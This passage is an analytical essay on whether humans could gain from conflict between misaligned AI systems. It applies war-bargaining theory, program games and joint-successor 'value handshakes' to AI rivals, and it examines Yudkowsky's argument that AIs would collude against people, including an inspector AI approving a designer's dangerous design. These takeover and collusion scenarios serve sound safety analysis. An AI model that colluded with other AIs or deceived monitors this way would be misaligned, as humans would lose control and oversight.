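# Whether people would gain anything from a war between powerful AI systems, and whether early competition would buy them time

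## The question and what "advantage" could mean

Companies and governments are trying to build AI systems that can plan, do research and act in the world as well as skilled people, or better. Most writing on the dangers of such systems is about one of them, or all of them together, turning against humanity. A smaller literature covers what would happen if several powerful systems had different goals and came into conflict. Weaker parties have sometimes gained when stronger ones fought, and people might hope to gain from a war between AI systems in the same way, but fighting where they live could also harm them.

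The question came up in a short exchange between Holden Karnofsky and a reader of his blog, Cold Takes. In June 2022 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an essay there called *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. By "defeat" he meant that everyone would be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He argued that AI systems could succeed at this and left aside whether they would ever try.

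### The argument from numbers

Other writers had already argued that superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities vastly beyond those of humans, could be dangerous because it might invent new weapons or manipulate people at will. Karnofsky thought AIs only about as capable as people could be dangerous too. His argument depends on a difference in cost: producing a system through training is much more expensive than running a copy of it afterwards.

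Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and imagined the first human-level system arriving around 2036. If training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, the same amount of computing would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the system to run some 300 million copies for a year each. He put this at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, which might bring their number into the billions.

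These inputs are uncertain. Some readers asked whether a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. Karnofsky answered that backers who had funded a speculative project would probably raise at least as much again once it had worked. The conclusion would also hold if the inputs were wrong by a fair amount. If training took a tenth as much computing power and running costs stayed the same, the developer could run 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces.

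The argument is more fragile in its premise that the AIs would cooperate. Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, picks out this premise, and much of the argument depends on it. Karnofsky did consider the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, so a balance of power would protect everyone. He replied that the balance would not help if the AIs collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to work together, because the important comparison would then be between the total number and resources of AIs and those of people. That seems right under those conditions, but if the 300 million copies split into two hostile camps, their total no longer measures the force that people face.

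### The comment and Karnofsky's reply

A reader of the essay on the same forum, which serves people interested in doing good as effectively as possible, asked what would happen if several powerful AIs with competing goals emerged at roughly the same time. The reader granted that intelligent agents seem to coordinate to get what they want, but suggested that powerful AIs that pushed their goals to extremes might come into conflict over even a very small difference between those goals.

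The comment leaves open whether humans could take advantage of the rivalry. Its second point is that a war between powerful AIs looks bad either way. The comparison is with human wars, which may eventually benefit some animals but still leave humans with most of the power to shape the world. Its third point is that fierce early competition might give people time to react before one AI dominates the others and turns to the wider world.

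The analogy with animals suggests that bystanders to other people's wars seldom end up in charge, but not that they end up worse off. Under the analogy, some animals may even do better. This distinction matters little to someone who regards the loss of human control as the catastrophe. Karnofsky is close to that view. He expects that AIs able to defeat people would run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have, possibly goals unrelated to anything humans value. Someone who cares mainly about whether people live, and how well, needs a separate argument about the damage a war would do.

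Karnofsky replied (collected on the forum in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*) that these questions were outside the scope of his essay, which was about what would happen if AIs were aimed at defeating humanity. He thought it was unclear whether AIs would share many of their goals, or would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. But he considered the probability of each "at least reasonably high" if developers used highly similar processes to make all the AIs, because they would then probably resemble each other in many ways more than they resembled people.

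Karnofsky's reply bears on whether a war would happen, not on what people would gain from one. Similarity can also lead to conflict. Two people who both want the last seat in a lifeboat have the same goal, in a sense, and fight because of it. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, starts from much the same likeness but concludes that the AIs would be rivals. Wu argues that training may reinforce in every system the goal of not being switched off, so different projects may produce AIs with similar abilities and habits, which leads to a stalemate among competitors. Whether similarity makes for peace depends on whether the AIs aim at one shared result or each at its own survival and resources, and Karnofsky's reply doesn't settle that.

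### Misaligned AI, takeover and the number of powers

In these arguments, an AI system has a goal if it steers towards some result in many different circumstances and works around obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want, including the people who built it. It need not be broken or malicious, and it may work very competently towards a result that nobody chose.

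Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's will. This is broader than Karnofsky's "defeat", since a takeover could leave most people alive and even comfortable, but with no say in what happens next.

In a unipolar outcome, one AI system holds decisive power over everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the related term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could also be a human government. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems hold real power and none can disable the others. Wu also requires that the systems have different goals and that the arrangement stay stable for a significant time, though not for ever. It would end if one system gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all its rivals.

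In a multipolar outcome, power is divided among AIs, but people may have none, so the analogy with a constitution's separation of powers doesn't show that the outcome is safe. In Wu's own worst case, many AIs rule the earth and people serve them as slaves until the AIs no longer need slaves. A multipolar outcome also doesn't imply war. The AIs might trade, deter one another, or collude, which here means that AI systems with different goals work together against the people they are supposed to serve. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes one such scenario, in which AIs in different roles across society together cause humans to lose control.

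Copies of an AI that share a goal count as one side, so Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies could amount to far fewer sides. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. If that is about right, a conflict between AIs would be more like one among a few great powers than one among millions of individuals, and people would need to understand only a few rivals to play one against another.

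### Whose conflict it is

People use "AI competition" for several very different contests. Companies race to release better models and win customers. States may fight wars using weapons and intelligence systems that rely on AI. And AI systems might struggle against each other for goals of their own, whatever their owners would prefer. The reader's comment and everything that follows from it concern this last possibility.

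One way to tell a war between states from a war between AI systems is to ask whose order would end the fighting. If two governments sign a ceasefire and their drones land, the war was between states, however capable the drones were. It was between AI systems if they kept fighting after the ceasefire, or if they had steered the governments into war for their own purposes.

The distinction matters most for the claim about time. The commenter suggests that early competition might help people because AIs would hold each other back. Competition between developers could easily leave people with less time, because a company that fears losing the race has a reason to skip precautions. Wu recommends that each country develop its own AI system, as a route to a multipolar outcome, but also warns that a vicious competition resembling an arms race makes domination by a single AI more likely.

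One contest can still contribute to another. A close race between developers is the most obvious way for several AIs of similar strength to exist at once, and a war between states would give those AIs access to weapons.

### Three senses of "advantage"

Suppose that two misaligned AIs do fight. People could gain an advantage in at least three senses.

People could have a better bargaining position. Each AI might want something that people can give or withhold, such as electricity, repairs or access to a building, and might offer more for it because its rival is bidding too. This helps people only if they use it to get something, and it may not outlast the fight. A commenter on a linkpost to Robin Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk* expects that AIs could compete furiously and still cut people out of any deal they reached with each other, as European powers often did to their native allies.

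People could gain a better chance of survival, or better lives, without gaining power. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out. Wu offers a reason to expect something similar under rival AIs. One AI may think that human extinction would help its opponents more than itself, and step in to prevent it. This mechanism is plausible, but war could also give an AI a motive to attack people that it would have lacked in peacetime, if it thinks they are useful to its opponent.

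People could also gain time, meaning a longer period before any one system dominates, in which they can still act. Wu also suggests that an AI might deal with its rivals before it deals with humans, who could meanwhile recover and covertly build up their strength. The extra time improves people's prospects only if they use it to act. If they spend two extra years arguing about whether there is a problem, they gain two years of ordinary life, which is worth something, but their prospects are no better.

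People could easily have one of these without the others. Imagine two AIs that both depend on a dam run by human engineers. The AIs compete for the engineers' help by offering medicines for their town and promises about the future, which gives the engineers more leverage than they have ever had. On the ninth day, the losing AI destroys the dam to deny it to its rival, and the town floods, killing the engineers. They had leverage, but the war gave them only nine days. Now suppose that robots run the dam and the two AIs are so evenly matched that neither dares to move for three years. People gain three years but have no leverage, because they have nothing to offer either AI.

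Whether a war is an advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Wu concludes that people are safer with competing AIs than under one dominant AI. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that people gain from a war. That would require comparing the war with the same AIs at peace, since people might be safe because of the balance between the AIs and lose that safety once fighting starts. Both situations may also be far worse than one in which nobody built misaligned AIs. A person can consistently believe that several misaligned AIs are better than one, that a war between them would be a disaster, and that it would be best to have none.

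### Near human ability or far beyond it

The answers may also change with how capable the AIs are. Karnofsky starts with 300 million human-level AI copies and about 5 billion people of working age. If those copies split evenly into two hostile camps, people outnumber each camp by more than thirty to one, own the hardware at first, and could plausibly decide the outcome. That might not last long, because he expects the AI population to grow fast. If the systems were far superior to any human, the support of the whole human race might be worth almost nothing to either side, and a war might end before governments could respond.

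It therefore matters how long the world spends between these two conditions. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superhuman AI, argues that if AIs about as good as people at software engineering, computer security and other remote work exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a crucially different world, because the earlier AIs will already be in it. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* goes further, arguing that a takeover requires more ability as the general level of technology rises, and that a world full of very smart AIs is harder to seize because many of them have a stake in preventing it. That may well be true, but an AI can have a stake in stopping a rival without having any in what happens to people.

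"Near human" and "far superior" are also crude categories, because a system can be near human in some abilities and far superior in others. In 2022 Wu noted that AI still relied on people for maintenance, such as the water cooling of large computers, and was poor at supplying itself. An AI might outclass every human scientist and still need technicians to keep its servers cool. Those technicians would have bargaining power, even if the AI's research was moving too fast for anyone to use the extra time.

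## Whether rival AIs would fight or strike a deal

Rival AIs might not go to war, in which case people would have no war to exploit. War destroys things that both sides want, so two AIs that foresee this should look for an agreement that gives each at least what it would expect to get from fighting.

The reasoning comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever take their states to war when they know beforehand that war is destructive. An explanation has to show why the two sides missed a settlement that both would have preferred, not just that each had something to gain.

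### What both sides lose by fighting

Suppose two AIs, A and B, want the same stock of computers, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 in the fighting. On average, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war and B gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is lost, so both would do better with any split that gives A more than 0.5 but less than 0.7.

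Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning, the range runs from p minus A's costs to p plus B's costs, so its width is the sum of their costs. The range still exists when one side is much stronger. If A's chance were 0.9 and each side's costs were 0.1, it would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would get a worse deal, but the two sides would still avoid war.

The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. An AI that preferred a 60 percent chance of everything to a guaranteed 60 percent share might turn down splits that a more cautious AI would accept.

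### Hidden strength, doubtful promises and prizes that cannot be divided

Bargaining can fail because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B has a weapon that A hasn't seen and puts its own chance at 0.7. A won't settle for less than 0.5 and B won't settle for less than 0.6, so no split satisfies both. B could prevent the war by demonstrating the weapon, but that would help A prepare a defence, so B may keep it hidden. Merely announcing the weapon would prove nothing, because A would expect B to claim a secret weapon whether or not it had one.

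Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed mere claims about the army's quality, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

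A may also be unsure how much a war would harm B. Suppose the harm is either 0.1, in which case B would let A have up to 0.7, or 0.3, in which case B would let A have up to 0.9. A can safely demand 0.7, or it can demand 0.9 and risk a war worth 0.5 to it. The larger demand has the higher expected value whenever A thinks the chance that the harm is only 0.1 is below one half. So a rational A might accept a risk of war of almost one half.

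Another obstacle to a deal is that each side may have reason to break it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the example with the computers, suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first but only 0.4 if B does. A then needs a share of at least 0.7 to hold back and B needs at least 0.5. Those shares add up to more than the total, so no split is safe from a surprise attack. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

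Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. He finds that European leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about that advantage. He thinks it is more likely to worsen other problems by narrowing the range of workable deals. It could matter more between AIs that attack through computer networks. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, which is about states that control their AI, points out that a non-aggression pact is hard to enforce when such intrusions may go undetected.

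Finally, the prize may be indivisible, like a throne. Fearon found this the least convincing of his three explanations, since rivals can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is really a problem of keeping promises. A lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it to war, but the loser can still choose to fight after the draw. If Powell is right, two AIs with goals that leave nothing to share could still avoid war, but they would need a lottery that the loser can't back out of.

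The model describes when war is possible but doesn't predict whether it will happen. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining an individual war amounts to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The model is more useful for asking which changes would make a war between AIs more or less likely.

### When one side is about to lose its lead

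Powell's main point is about how quickly power shifts. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, each side loses 1 in total, and the winner gets the whole prize from then on. A would have a 0.6 probability of winning now, but B is improving, so from the next period onwards A's probability would be only 0.2.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, the most B can give it immediately is the whole first period, worth 1. Nine periods then remain, and B could expect 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 from fighting over them. B won't keep to a peace that gives it less than 6.2, so A can count on at most 2.8 from them. Waiting therefore gives A at most 3.8, so it does better by attacking.

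This war is wasteful too. B can expect only 3 from it, so an agreement giving A 6 and B 4 over the ten periods would be better for both. But A knows that B would have no reason to stop at 4 once it was stronger, so A can't rely on the agreement, even though neither side has been deceived about anything. Fearon stresses in his account of preventive war that the declining side can have reason to fight even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once it was weaker.

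Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by fighting rises by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the amount B can secure rises by 3.2, from 3 to 6.2, and peace saves only 2, so the result is war. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in four steps of 0.1, one per period, instead of all at once, B could never expect more than 3.9 from a later war. A deal could then leave A with as much as 6.1, and A would have no reason to attack.

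The prize may itself be a source of power, as high ground is for an army. Powell describes models in which one side can give up such a prize bit by bit without a war, as long as small concessions have small effects. A concession that shifts the balance of power abruptly can cause a war. AIs could fight over computers and also use them to become more powerful. An AI might safely give up ordinary servers, but not the data centre where its rival would train a much stronger version of itself.

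Powell adds that war can break out even without a shift in power, because staying armed through a long peace may cost more than a war that removes the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of indefinitely deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. If A and B each had to spend 0.15 per period on guarding against the other, each would spend 1.5 over ten periods of peace but lose only 1 in the war. AIs that had to check every machine for a rival's intrusion could face the same choice.

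### Reading each other's code

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, they examined when such systems would fail to avoid conflict by themselves. One reason for optimism is that software can do things that governments can't. For example, Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AIs could make copies of themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies. The copies could report back only what was needed to reach a bargain.

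Game theorists have studied simple versions of the choice between fighting and striking a deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In a program game, each player instead submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives the simplest solution, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then betray.

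*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this solution is fragile because it requires the two programs' code to match exactly. Two programs that behave identically but differ by one variable name would betray each other. Later designs look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, or simulate that program. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing an opponent's code proved so unreliable in practice that the top finishers ignored it.

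Language models are much better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 84 percent of the time, even after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings. Newer models would probably do better.

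They also told agents built on one model, Kimi K2, to be cooperative, deceptive or simply self-interested, and had them write programs to play against each other. The deceptive and self-interested agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, both cooperation and deception could become established in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the self-interested type displaced the other two in a game about collecting coins on a grid. So being able to read each other's code made cooperation possible but did not make it the usual result.

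These games also differ greatly from two AIs inspecting each other. The programs were short and written in Python, whereas a modern AI's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. In the games, the program a player shows is the one that plays, but a real AI could show its rival a peaceful copy and run something else. The rival would also need some way to check what was running on every machine that mattered.

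If AIs could prove their strength safely, they could overcome the difficulty Japan had in 1904. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) analysed agents that reveal their secrets only if the other side has committed to particular behaviour. An AI could then prove its strength once its rival had committed not to exploit what it learned. They give conditions under which such agents can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator, and describe the result as a model of ideal cooperation.

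Inspection helps with hidden information, but it can also reveal a reason to fight. Powell argues that uncertainty can't explain every war, because some begin when uncertainty ends. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more confident that it could not satisfy Hitler. If A inspects B and learns that B will be far stronger next month, A has a reason to attack now, and only a commitment that B can't later break would remove that reason.

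### Building a joint successor

One such commitment would be for A and B to build a new AI together and hand everything over to it. Clifton calls this a "value handshake", in which the successor's goal is to act according to the treaty. In the ten-period example, A and B would both do better than by fighting if the successor used resources worth 6 for A's goal and resources worth 4 for B's. The handover would also remove the problem of B's growing strength, because no separate B would be left to demand more.

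A treaty could give the successor a weighted mix of the two AIs' goals, but some mixes would leave one AI with nothing it wants. Suppose A wants as many paperclips as possible, B wants as many staples as possible, and a paperclip and a staple take the same resources to make. A successor that valued a paperclip at 0.6 and a staple at 0.4 would make only paperclips. B would do better with a fixed share of the resources, or with a lottery to decide which goal the successor adopts.

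The handover is the more serious difficulty. Each side has to verify that the successor matches the treaty's description and that the other side hasn't kept back weapons or a hidden copy. An AI that gives up its machines first is vulnerable until its rival does the same. Transferring control in small, matched steps would reduce the danger, but only if no step abruptly shifts the balance of power.

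### Why these abilities might not prevent a war

Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fight despite such possibilities. Making themselves transparent might take time and effort that they can't spare while a rival is catching up. They might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or examine an opponent's inner workings. And very complex AIs might never be able to verify each other fully, because predicting what one would do could require simulations that take a lot of computing power.

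Two of these reasons apply mainly to an early period, and I think they matter more than the others for whether people could exploit a war. During that period, AIs may not be much better than governments at making credible promises, and their relative power may change much faster than that of governments.

Being good at making commitments can also cause conflict. Suppose A irrevocably commits to taking at least 0.65 of the computers, and B, not knowing this, commits to taking at least 0.4. Each demand alone falls within the bargaining range, but together they come to 1.05, so the AIs fight even though both know the odds and can keep their word. *Boomerang* proposes a mandatory delay before commitments become binding, during which each side can withdraw its commitment in response to the other's. This helps only if both sides have adopted the delay beforehand.

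Some AIs might also mind war less than the model assumes. Clifton considers an AI that values harm to its rival, and notes that training could encourage such spite if it rewards doing better than opponents instead of doing well. If each AI in the original example counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of half a unit to itself, the range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If each counts it as a loss of a full unit, the range disappears. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder ones would still leave less room for error.

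### What carries over from a war between AIs and people

In the closest detailed study, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that war between AIs and humanity is a serious risk because the two sides would misjudge each other's strength, the balance of power would shift, and they would lack shared conventions for limiting a war. Some of these reasons apply better than others to a war between AIs.

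Much of what he writes about misjudged strength also applies to a war between AIs. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there would be no earlier wars between AIs to learn from. But some of his reasons depend on the differences between people and machines. He expects humans to be overconfident because many can't imagine AIs as anything but docile servants, and he expects the two to analyse evidence differently. Two AIs wouldn't make the first error. If developers had trained them by similar methods, they might also analyse evidence similarly, although they could then make the same mistakes.

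Shifting power carries over in a changed form. Goldstein expects AIs to gain on humanity through larger training runs, sudden new abilities and AI's contribution to its own improvement. Between two AIs, both are growing, and only a change in their relative strength matters. If each thinks it equally likely that either will leap ahead, neither has a clear reason to attack first. The danger comes when one can foresee that it will fall behind, perhaps because its rival has just acquired more computing power. (Whether such an AI would also turn on people too early is a separate matter.)

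Goldstein's point about shared conventions is his weakest when applied to a war between AIs. States have limited their wars by respecting boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein argues that AIs and people may be too different to share such boundaries, since an AI may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return. Two AIs would both have data centres, power supplies and stored copies of themselves, so they could easily agree not to attack these. But such an agreement could protect everything the AIs value and still leave hospitals and farms unprotected.

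Very little formal work covers people and several AIs at once. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models one AI facing human overseers and finds no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by taking over. He notes that two misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans or compete with each other, but leaves the analysis of that case to future work.

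### What each outcome would leave for people

If the AIs fight, people get the rivalry they hoped to exploit, but they also suffer whatever damage the fighting does. Fearon's model doesn't imply that this damage would be small. In the model, a settlement is attractive because of what the two sides themselves would lose by fighting, and a misaligned AI may not count the destruction of a city as a loss. Two AIs could therefore lose little in a war that ruins the people living around them.

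If the AIs divide the prize and stay armed, the outcome is multipolar and people may still have some leverage. Suppose their help would raise A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.7. The bargaining range for A's share of the prize then moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.8, so their help is worth about 0.1 of the prize to A. The threat of war can therefore give people something to bargain with even if no war happens, though the AIs might still reach a deal that excludes them.

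A joint successor would be the worst of these outcomes for anyone hoping to play one AI against another. It would turn two rivals into a single power with the resources of both, and people would gain only the time the AIs spent negotiating. Such a deal also becomes easier as AIs get better at inspecting each other and designing new systems. People who hope to exploit a conflict would probably have to do so early, while the AIs were still bad at making peace and needed human help.

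## Whether rival AIs would unite against people

So far, A and B have bargained over a prize that no third party held. In practice, people would start out owning nearly all the computers, power stations and factories that two misaligned AIs might want. A and B could stop competing over the little they hold and work together to take what people hold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, thinks rival AIs would naturally unite against people. In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect such AI to kill everyone, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and writes that the obvious equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

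His conclusion needs three premises. The AIs must gain more by dividing up what people hold than by helping people against rival AIs. They must be able to reach an agreement and keep it, at least until people have lost control. And people must be unable to join the agreement or break it.

Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) also requires the agents to communicate, openly or implicitly. Yudkowsky also worries about AIs that never exchange a message but each work out what the other will do, and the narrower definition could leave them out.

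### What the AIs would gain

Suppose A and B each control 5 units of resources and people control 90. If the AIs join forces, are certain to win and split everything evenly, each ends up with 50. If A instead helps people defeat B and takes everything B had, it ends up with 10. People could give A more from their own 90, but they would have to give it 40 to match what it would get by joining B.

People would need to offer less if the conspiracy might fail. Suppose it has a 40 percent chance of success, and failure leaves both AIs with nothing. Each then expects 20 units from it, and people would need to add only 10 to match that. So this premise depends heavily on how likely a takeover is to work, and on whether A would trust people to deliver what they offered.

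Whether the AIs unite also depends on how much people still own. If people hold only 10 units and each AI holds 45, each AI gains 5 by robbing people and splitting the proceeds, whereas A could gain 45 by defeating B. People are the better target while they are rich and poorly defended. Once they have lost most of their wealth, the AIs have more reason to turn on each other, but by then people have little left to save or offer.

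Two AIs, A and B, could both gain by uniting against people even if each wants to reshape the whole universe. Say that control of the universe is worth 1 to the AI that has it and 0 to the one that doesn't. If people switch both AIs off, each gets 0. If the AIs defeat people and toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. Some critics argue that A has no more reason to side with B than with people, because one AI's gain is the other's loss. That would be true only if their goals were direct opposites, so that B's victory was worth −1 to A. The coin toss would then be worth 0 to A, no better than being switched off.

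But the critics have a point that the AIs might not side with each other. When three parties each want everything, any two can gain by uniting against the third, so A could ally with people against B. Because the possible gains don't determine which pair will form, the argument that the AIs would unite rests mostly on the idea that they would find it easier to make deals with each other than with people.

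### If some of the AIs partly care about people

The argument also assumes that none of the AIs cares about people. Developers are trying to build AIs that do, and a partial success could change the alliances. AIs that all gave some weight to human welfare would have one goal in common, however much they differed otherwise, and could organise around it. The remaining AIs would have only convenience to hold them together. Optimists compare this to the Second World War, in which the democracies had more in common with each other than Germany had with Japan. (The democracies also needed the Soviet Union, with which they had much less in common.)

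A group of partly aligned AIs might even do better for people than any one of them would alone. Suppose 100 equally powerful AIs each put a weight of 0.3 on human welfare and 0.7 on some peculiar goal, and that every goal takes the same resources to advance. They give all their resources to a joint successor that pursues the average of their goals. If the 100 peculiar goals all differ, each has a weight of only 0.007 in the average, so the successor devotes everything to human welfare. Each AI values this outcome at 0.3, but would value the outcome at only 0.007 if every AI used its own 1 percent of the resources for its peculiar goal, so they all prefer the joint successor.

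However, if training has given all 100 AIs the same peculiar goal, that goal has a weight of 0.7 in the average and people get nothing. This case is more worrying because developers use similar data and methods, so their mistakes would probably be similar. The AIs would also need roughly equal power, since one that controlled most of the computers and cared nothing for people would have no need to join. A partly aligned AI might also want something unpleasant, such as keeping everybody drugged because it valued only human happiness.

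### Reaching an agreement without talking

Even if none of the AIs cares about people, they would still have to agree on a plan while people are watching. In the most ambitious version of the collusion argument, they could do this without communicating.

The argument starts from the idea that an agent with a given goal in a given situation has some best action, and that good reasoning is whatever finds that action. People reason badly in many different ways, but methods that work well should resemble each other. As AIs improved, they would therefore come to reason alike, even if one wanted paperclips and the other staples. One could then predict the other by examining its own reasoning, much as you could predict an exact copy of yourself better than you could predict a stranger.

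Now suppose people keep A and B apart and reward either one for betraying the other. A sees that B faces the same choice and will reason about it in the same way. Either both will betray each other, which benefits people, or both will conspire and share the proceeds honestly, so A picks whichever of these outcomes it prefers. It can't plan to cheat at the last moment, because B would have the same plan. Under theories known as logical decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons like it.

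Something similar could happen with human suspects. Two old friends agree to tell the police that they were at a café. When the police question them separately, each correctly guesses what the other will say they ate. A third suspect, whom neither knows well, tells a story that doesn't fit, and he takes the blame even though the friends never meant to frame him. People would be in the third suspect's position, because they don't reason as the AIs do and the AIs can't predict them as well as they can predict each other.

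Yudkowsky's point 35 applies the idea to AIs that check each other's work. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another inspects the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants staples, and the inspector secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves its designs. If the inspector can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design, even if the designer never learns what the inspector wants.

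The weak step is the assumption that AIs that reason well will reason alike. Two chess programs can both play far better than any human and still choose different moves in the same position. A and B would also have different information and amounts of computing power, and they would have to settle on the same deal out of many. If A has 60 percent of their combined strength, it may think a 60:40 split is obvious, while B thinks the same of an even split. Even if they agreed on the terms, a takeover would require them to time their actions and correct mistakes, which is hard to do without communicating.

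### An ally that plans to destroy you

Another problem with any alliance between AIs that each want everything is that each expects the other to turn on it eventually. One sceptic illustrates this with a table showing each AI's percentage chance of final victory, with A's chance first.

| | B attacks | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| **A waits** | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

If both AIs wait and build up their strength, they are sure to defeat people, and each then has an even chance of beating the other. If A attacks while B waits, A has a 51 percent chance of winning and B has a 10 percent chance, so there is a 39 percent chance that neither wins. If both attack, the chance that neither wins is 60 percent.

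A does better by attacking, whatever B does. It gets 51 instead of 50 if B waits, and 20 instead of 10 if B attacks. The same is true for B, so both attack and each gets 20, when each could have had 50 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the failure to cooperate is good for people.

The dilemma depends on a single percentage point. If attacking a waiting partner gave A a 49 percent chance instead of 51, A would prefer to wait if B also waited. But A would still do badly if it waited and B attacked, so the alliance would still need a lot of trust. A would have to be about 91 percent sure that B would wait before waiting was worth the risk.

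Similar reasoning might supply it. If s is the probability that B makes the same choice as A, then with the original numbers waiting is worth 50s + 10(1 − s) to A, and attacking is worth 20s + 51(1 − s). Waiting is better if s is above 41/71, or about 58 percent, so the AIs wouldn't have to be near copies of each other. But many decision theorists would reject this calculation, because A's choice doesn't cause B's. Whatever B has decided, A does better by attacking, so an AI that reasoned this way would attack even an exact copy of itself.

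Repeated dealings are a more ordinary way to sustain an alliance, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* notes that self-interested agents can reach a collusive equilibrium in repeated games. Suppose A and B met repeatedly, played for the table's payoffs each time, and never cooperated again after a betrayal. By betraying B, A would gain 1 point now and lose 30 in every later meeting. A would do better to stay loyal as long as the chance of another meeting was always just over 3 percent or higher.

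However, the payoffs in the table are chances of winning everything, and an AI can win everything only once. Repetition could support small favours, such as sharing a discovery or keeping quiet about a partner's plans, but it can't prevent the final betrayal, because the loser won't be there to punish it. If both AIs know which meeting will be the last, each expects a betrayal then and has nothing to lose by betraying its partner at the meeting before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first. The AIs could avoid this if they didn't know when the end would come, or if they handed over to a joint successor, which would leave nobody to betray.

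The table gives a good reason to doubt that such an alliance would last, but it might not need to last long. Britain and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other and still fought Germany together until it surrendered. If A and B fall out only after people have lost control, their split comes too late to help people.

People would need the alliance to break before the two AIs had defeated them. That might happen if B is growing faster than A and A can see that it will be the weaker partner by then. An AI whose plan depends on people's trust has another reason to break the alliance early, because exposing its partner would win trust and remove a rival.

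### How good early AIs would be at conspiring

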